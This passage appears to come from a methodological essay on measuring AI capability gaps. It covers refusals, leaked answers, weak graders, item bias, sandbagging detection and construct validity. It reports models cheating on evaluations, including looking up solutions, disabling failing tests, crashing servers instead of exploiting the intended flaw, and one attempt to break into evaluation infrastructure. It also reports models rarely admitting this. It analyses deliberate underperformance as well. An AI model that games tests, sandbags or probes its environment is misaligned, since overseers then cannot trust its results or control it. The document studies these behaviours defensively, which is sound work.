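Giving both models the same token budget is fairer, but the size of the gap still depends on the budget chosen, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and they recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. A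 score that is still rising at the largest budget is only a lower bound on the model's capability. They also found that telling a model whether its last answer was correct helps a lot on some benchmarks and little on others, so both models need the same feedback.

As a further check, the evaluator can run each model with the prompts and tools developed for the other. If the lead shrinks or reverses, differences in elicitation explain at least part of the original lead.

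### Refusals scored as inability

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. If one model refuses 5% more of the items than another, and would have passed 60% of those extra items, counting refusals as failures creates a false gap of 3 points. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra's score ranged from 63% to 90% depending only on how refusals were treated. Leaving out refused items avoids the problem only if they are as difficult as the rest. They may not be, because a model may well refuse the most hazardous questions, which could also be the hardest.

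The provider's filters, rather than the model, cause some missing answers. Jin and colleagues report the empty replies in their persuasion test separately from the model's own refusals, because a filtered reply is not evidence of what the model can do.

The best check for errors caused by refusals is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. An evaluator without access to one can report two scores, one counting refusals as failures and the other counting them as passes. To rule a capability out, the evaluator should use the higher score.

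### Leaked answers

A model may pass an item because it saw the answer in training or because it found the answer during the test. Writing new items solves the first problem but not necessarily the second. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched its evaluation logs for cases where models had found answers during the test. On 40 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, one in which o3 had, and none for nine other models. If GPT-5 had attempted each exercise once, three such successes would have added 7.5 percentage points to its score. Pairing models on the same items doesn't remove this bias, because the models that found answers were the newer and more capable ones.

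Models attempt to cheat much more often than they succeed. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it tested attempted to cheat on its cyber tasks. It defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope or against its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs each. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating remains in its published results, but AISI also says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

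Evaluators can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts, which can also reveal broken tools and faulty tasks. After finding a leak, the evaluator should close it and run the item again. Changing the pass to a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without the leak.

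A few deliberately impossible items could provide another check for leaks and weak graders, because any pass must be illegitimate. Evaluators should use them only in a secure environment. AISI once misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's infrastructure.

### Wrong keys, weak graders and biased judges

Errors in an answer key usually affect threshold decisions more than comparisons. Suppose 5% of four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. A 3-point gap between two models shrinks only to about 2.8 points, but a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly scores 85.7%. If the cut score comes from experts who took the same test, the error partly cancels because the experts also lose points on the mismarked questions.

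Automatic graders can also accept invalid solutions. On CVE-Bench, a model has to attack a server through a particular known flaw, but the grader checks only whether the attack had the required effect. CAISI found that GPT-4o had crashed one server by flooding it with random data, without using the flaw. Four other models also found ways around the intended flaws, several of them on the same tasks. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, such as disabling the check that had failed. CAISI found no such passes among four other models. These passes raised o4-mini's score by about one percentage point, which would triple the false-alarm rate in the example above.

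Experts should re-examine items that strong models unexpectedly fail, passes that look suspicious, and a random sample of everything else. Correcting only the items that one model failed would favour that model.

Automated judges add their own errors. The judge that Jin and colleagues used overrated resistance to persuasion far more in unsafe conversations than in safe ones, so its errors may not cancel when an evaluator compares two models. If a judge gives higher scores to one model's style, scoring more responses gives a more precise estimate of a gap that includes this bias.

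Experts can measure a judge's bias toward one of two models by grading a random sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge and the experts disagree on 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts, 200 expert grades per model give an estimate of the bias with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 2,000 grades per model, so it may be cheaper to write items that don't need a judge.

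### Items that favour one family of models

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group of test-takers than for another group of the same ability. In the Rasch model, this adds a shift d to the item's difficulty for one group:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b − d)))

Suppose a fifth of the items are one logit harder for models from one developer. Near a success rate of 50%, these models lose 23 percentage points on those items and 4.6 points overall. If such shifts average out to zero across all possible items, they are part of the item noise ω², and adding items reduces their effect. But if they consistently favour one side, for example because the same people wrote all the items from the same sources, they cause a bias that more items of the same kind do not remove.

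Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much this matters for small differences. They used responses from thousands of open models in five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They estimated the models' abilities without using the family labels, and then measured how much easier or harder each item was for each family than those abilities predicted. They kept the half of the items with the smallest family effects, weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty, and rescored models from developers whose results had not influenced the selection.

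The overall rankings barely changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, among model pairs from different families that had scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places. With random subsets of the same length and composition, only 11% to 25% did. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third of the pairs swapped places with either kind of subset.

No family gained or lost consistently across the benchmarks, so an evaluator can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment per developer. A review of the questions' content also did not find what the affected items had in common. Zheng and Yang studied general benchmarks, and some of what they measured could be real differences in ability that their method did not capture. They claim only that a lead of less than a point may depend on which items the benchmark includes, not that the remaining items are a better measure.

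Translation can cause much larger shifts. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared item difficulty in other languages with that in English. On average, 31.8% of MMLU items shifted significantly, and the typical shift was 1.5 logits. A translated item set therefore needs its own calibration.

An evaluator who finds differential item functioning (DIF) in an item shouldn't automatically delete it, because whether the item belongs in the set depends on the threat model. If a model fails virology questions because it reads images badly, that failure is relevant only if the attacker would need help with images.

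#### Several abilities on one scale

Differential item functioning (DIF) can be a sign that a test measures more than one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the main patterns in models' scores across many benchmarks. The first, general capability, accounted for about half of the variance. A second, which was borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at computer-based tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from others, and Claude models scored highest on it.

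Two models with the same overall score can differ in the skill that a threat requires. A single scale can also combine abilities that work against each other, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the score for the second ability before averaging their eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between 25 random items and the full average rose from 0.65 to 0.82. This helped more than any item-selection method they tried. Evaluators should decide which abilities belong together before they improve the precision of a combined score.

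### Sandbagging as a measurement problem

Sandbagging is a bias that the model itself introduces. Evaluators can look for it with person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a pattern of responses is for a test-taker of the estimated ability. A common one starts from the logarithm of the pattern's probability,

l₀ = Σ [xⱼ ln Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ)],

where xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and Pⱼ is the predicted probability of a pass. Subtracting the expected value of l₀ and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A strongly negative value means that the model failed items it should have passed, or passed items it should have failed.

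For example, a model might answer five items that are 2 logits below its ability and five that are 2 logits above it. If it passes the five easy items and fails the five hard ones, the person-fit statistic l_z is +1.2. If it passes three easy items and two hard ones, its total score and estimated ability are the same, but l_z is −2.7.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench requests. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In one version the instruction applied to every request, in another only to the model's weakest category, and in the third only to requests containing a trigger phrase. A run was flagged if its l_z value fell in the lowest tenth of values from 171 ordinary models, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows how many runs person-fit flagged for each version.

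| Requests affected | Plain instruction | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Those with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The person-fit check flagged 80% to 100% of the selective runs under each version, but only 35% of the uniform ones, because a model that changes its behaviour everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. A second check therefore compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

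The results are promising, but each cell of the table has only ten or eleven runs. The 95% interval for 8 of 10 is 49% to 94%. The combined false-alarm rate is also likely to exceed 10%, because either check can raise an alarm. If one model in 20 sandbags and person-fit detects 90% of those at a 10% false-alarm rate, only about a third of the flagged models are sandbagging, so a flag is a reason to investigate further.

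It is doubtful how far the findings carry over to dangerous capabilities. The models were following an instruction, and the test measured refusals, so "sandbagging" here meant refusing more than usual. A model hiding its skill at cyberattacks could pass the easier items and fail everything above a chosen difficulty. Its responses would then look like a weaker model's, and person-fit would find nothing unusual. Comparison with earlier estimates doesn't help with a new model, because it has no record of honest responses. False alarms are also more likely near a threshold, where item difficulties are uncertain and DIF can make responses look unusual even when a model isn't sandbagging.

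Redwood Research describes a more direct approach, which is to train the model on similar tasks so that underperforming lowers its reward. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the graders can recognise better work. For example, if a developer trains on five dangerous tasks and tests on five others, the training does not penalise a model that sandbags only on one of the test tasks.

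Developers can test the method on a model they have trained to hide a known ability, and see whether further training recovers it. But a model that learned to sandbag by itself might hide its abilities differently, and this test can't show whether the method would recover an ability that nobody has observed.

### Whether a higher score means more danger

An unbiased score can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

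*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements that evaluators can check with data. Tests of the same capability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other capabilities (discriminant validity). The second requirement is hard to meet when general capability dominates almost every benchmark. A 3-point gain in virology may only mean that the new model follows instructions better or formats answers more carefully. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such side skills separately. An evaluator could also give the old and new models harmless biology questions of similar difficulty and format. If the new model also scores 3 points higher on those, the virology gain is not evidence of a specific improvement in virology.

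A valid test still has to represent what an attacker could achieve. Redwood Research's approach replaces the attackers with a red team that is at least as capable. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are likely to be more skilled. If the contractors fail, that result can put an upper limit on the risk from lone terrorists under present conditions. The developer has to repeat the evaluation as tools and training methods improve. If the model's weights are public, no red team can represent everyone who might work on it.

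The effect of a score difference on real-world harm can be less certain than the difference itself. Suppose a new model leads by 3 points, with an interval from 1 to 5, and each point raises an attacker's chance of success by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The attacker's chance then rises by between 0.1 and 5 percentage points. An unlimited number of items would narrow this only to between 0.3 and 3, still a tenfold range. Narrowing it further requires studies of people attempting the real work, like the laboratory trial with 153 participants. Once the standard error is down to about a point, an evaluator would probably learn more about the danger from another such trial than from another thousand questions.
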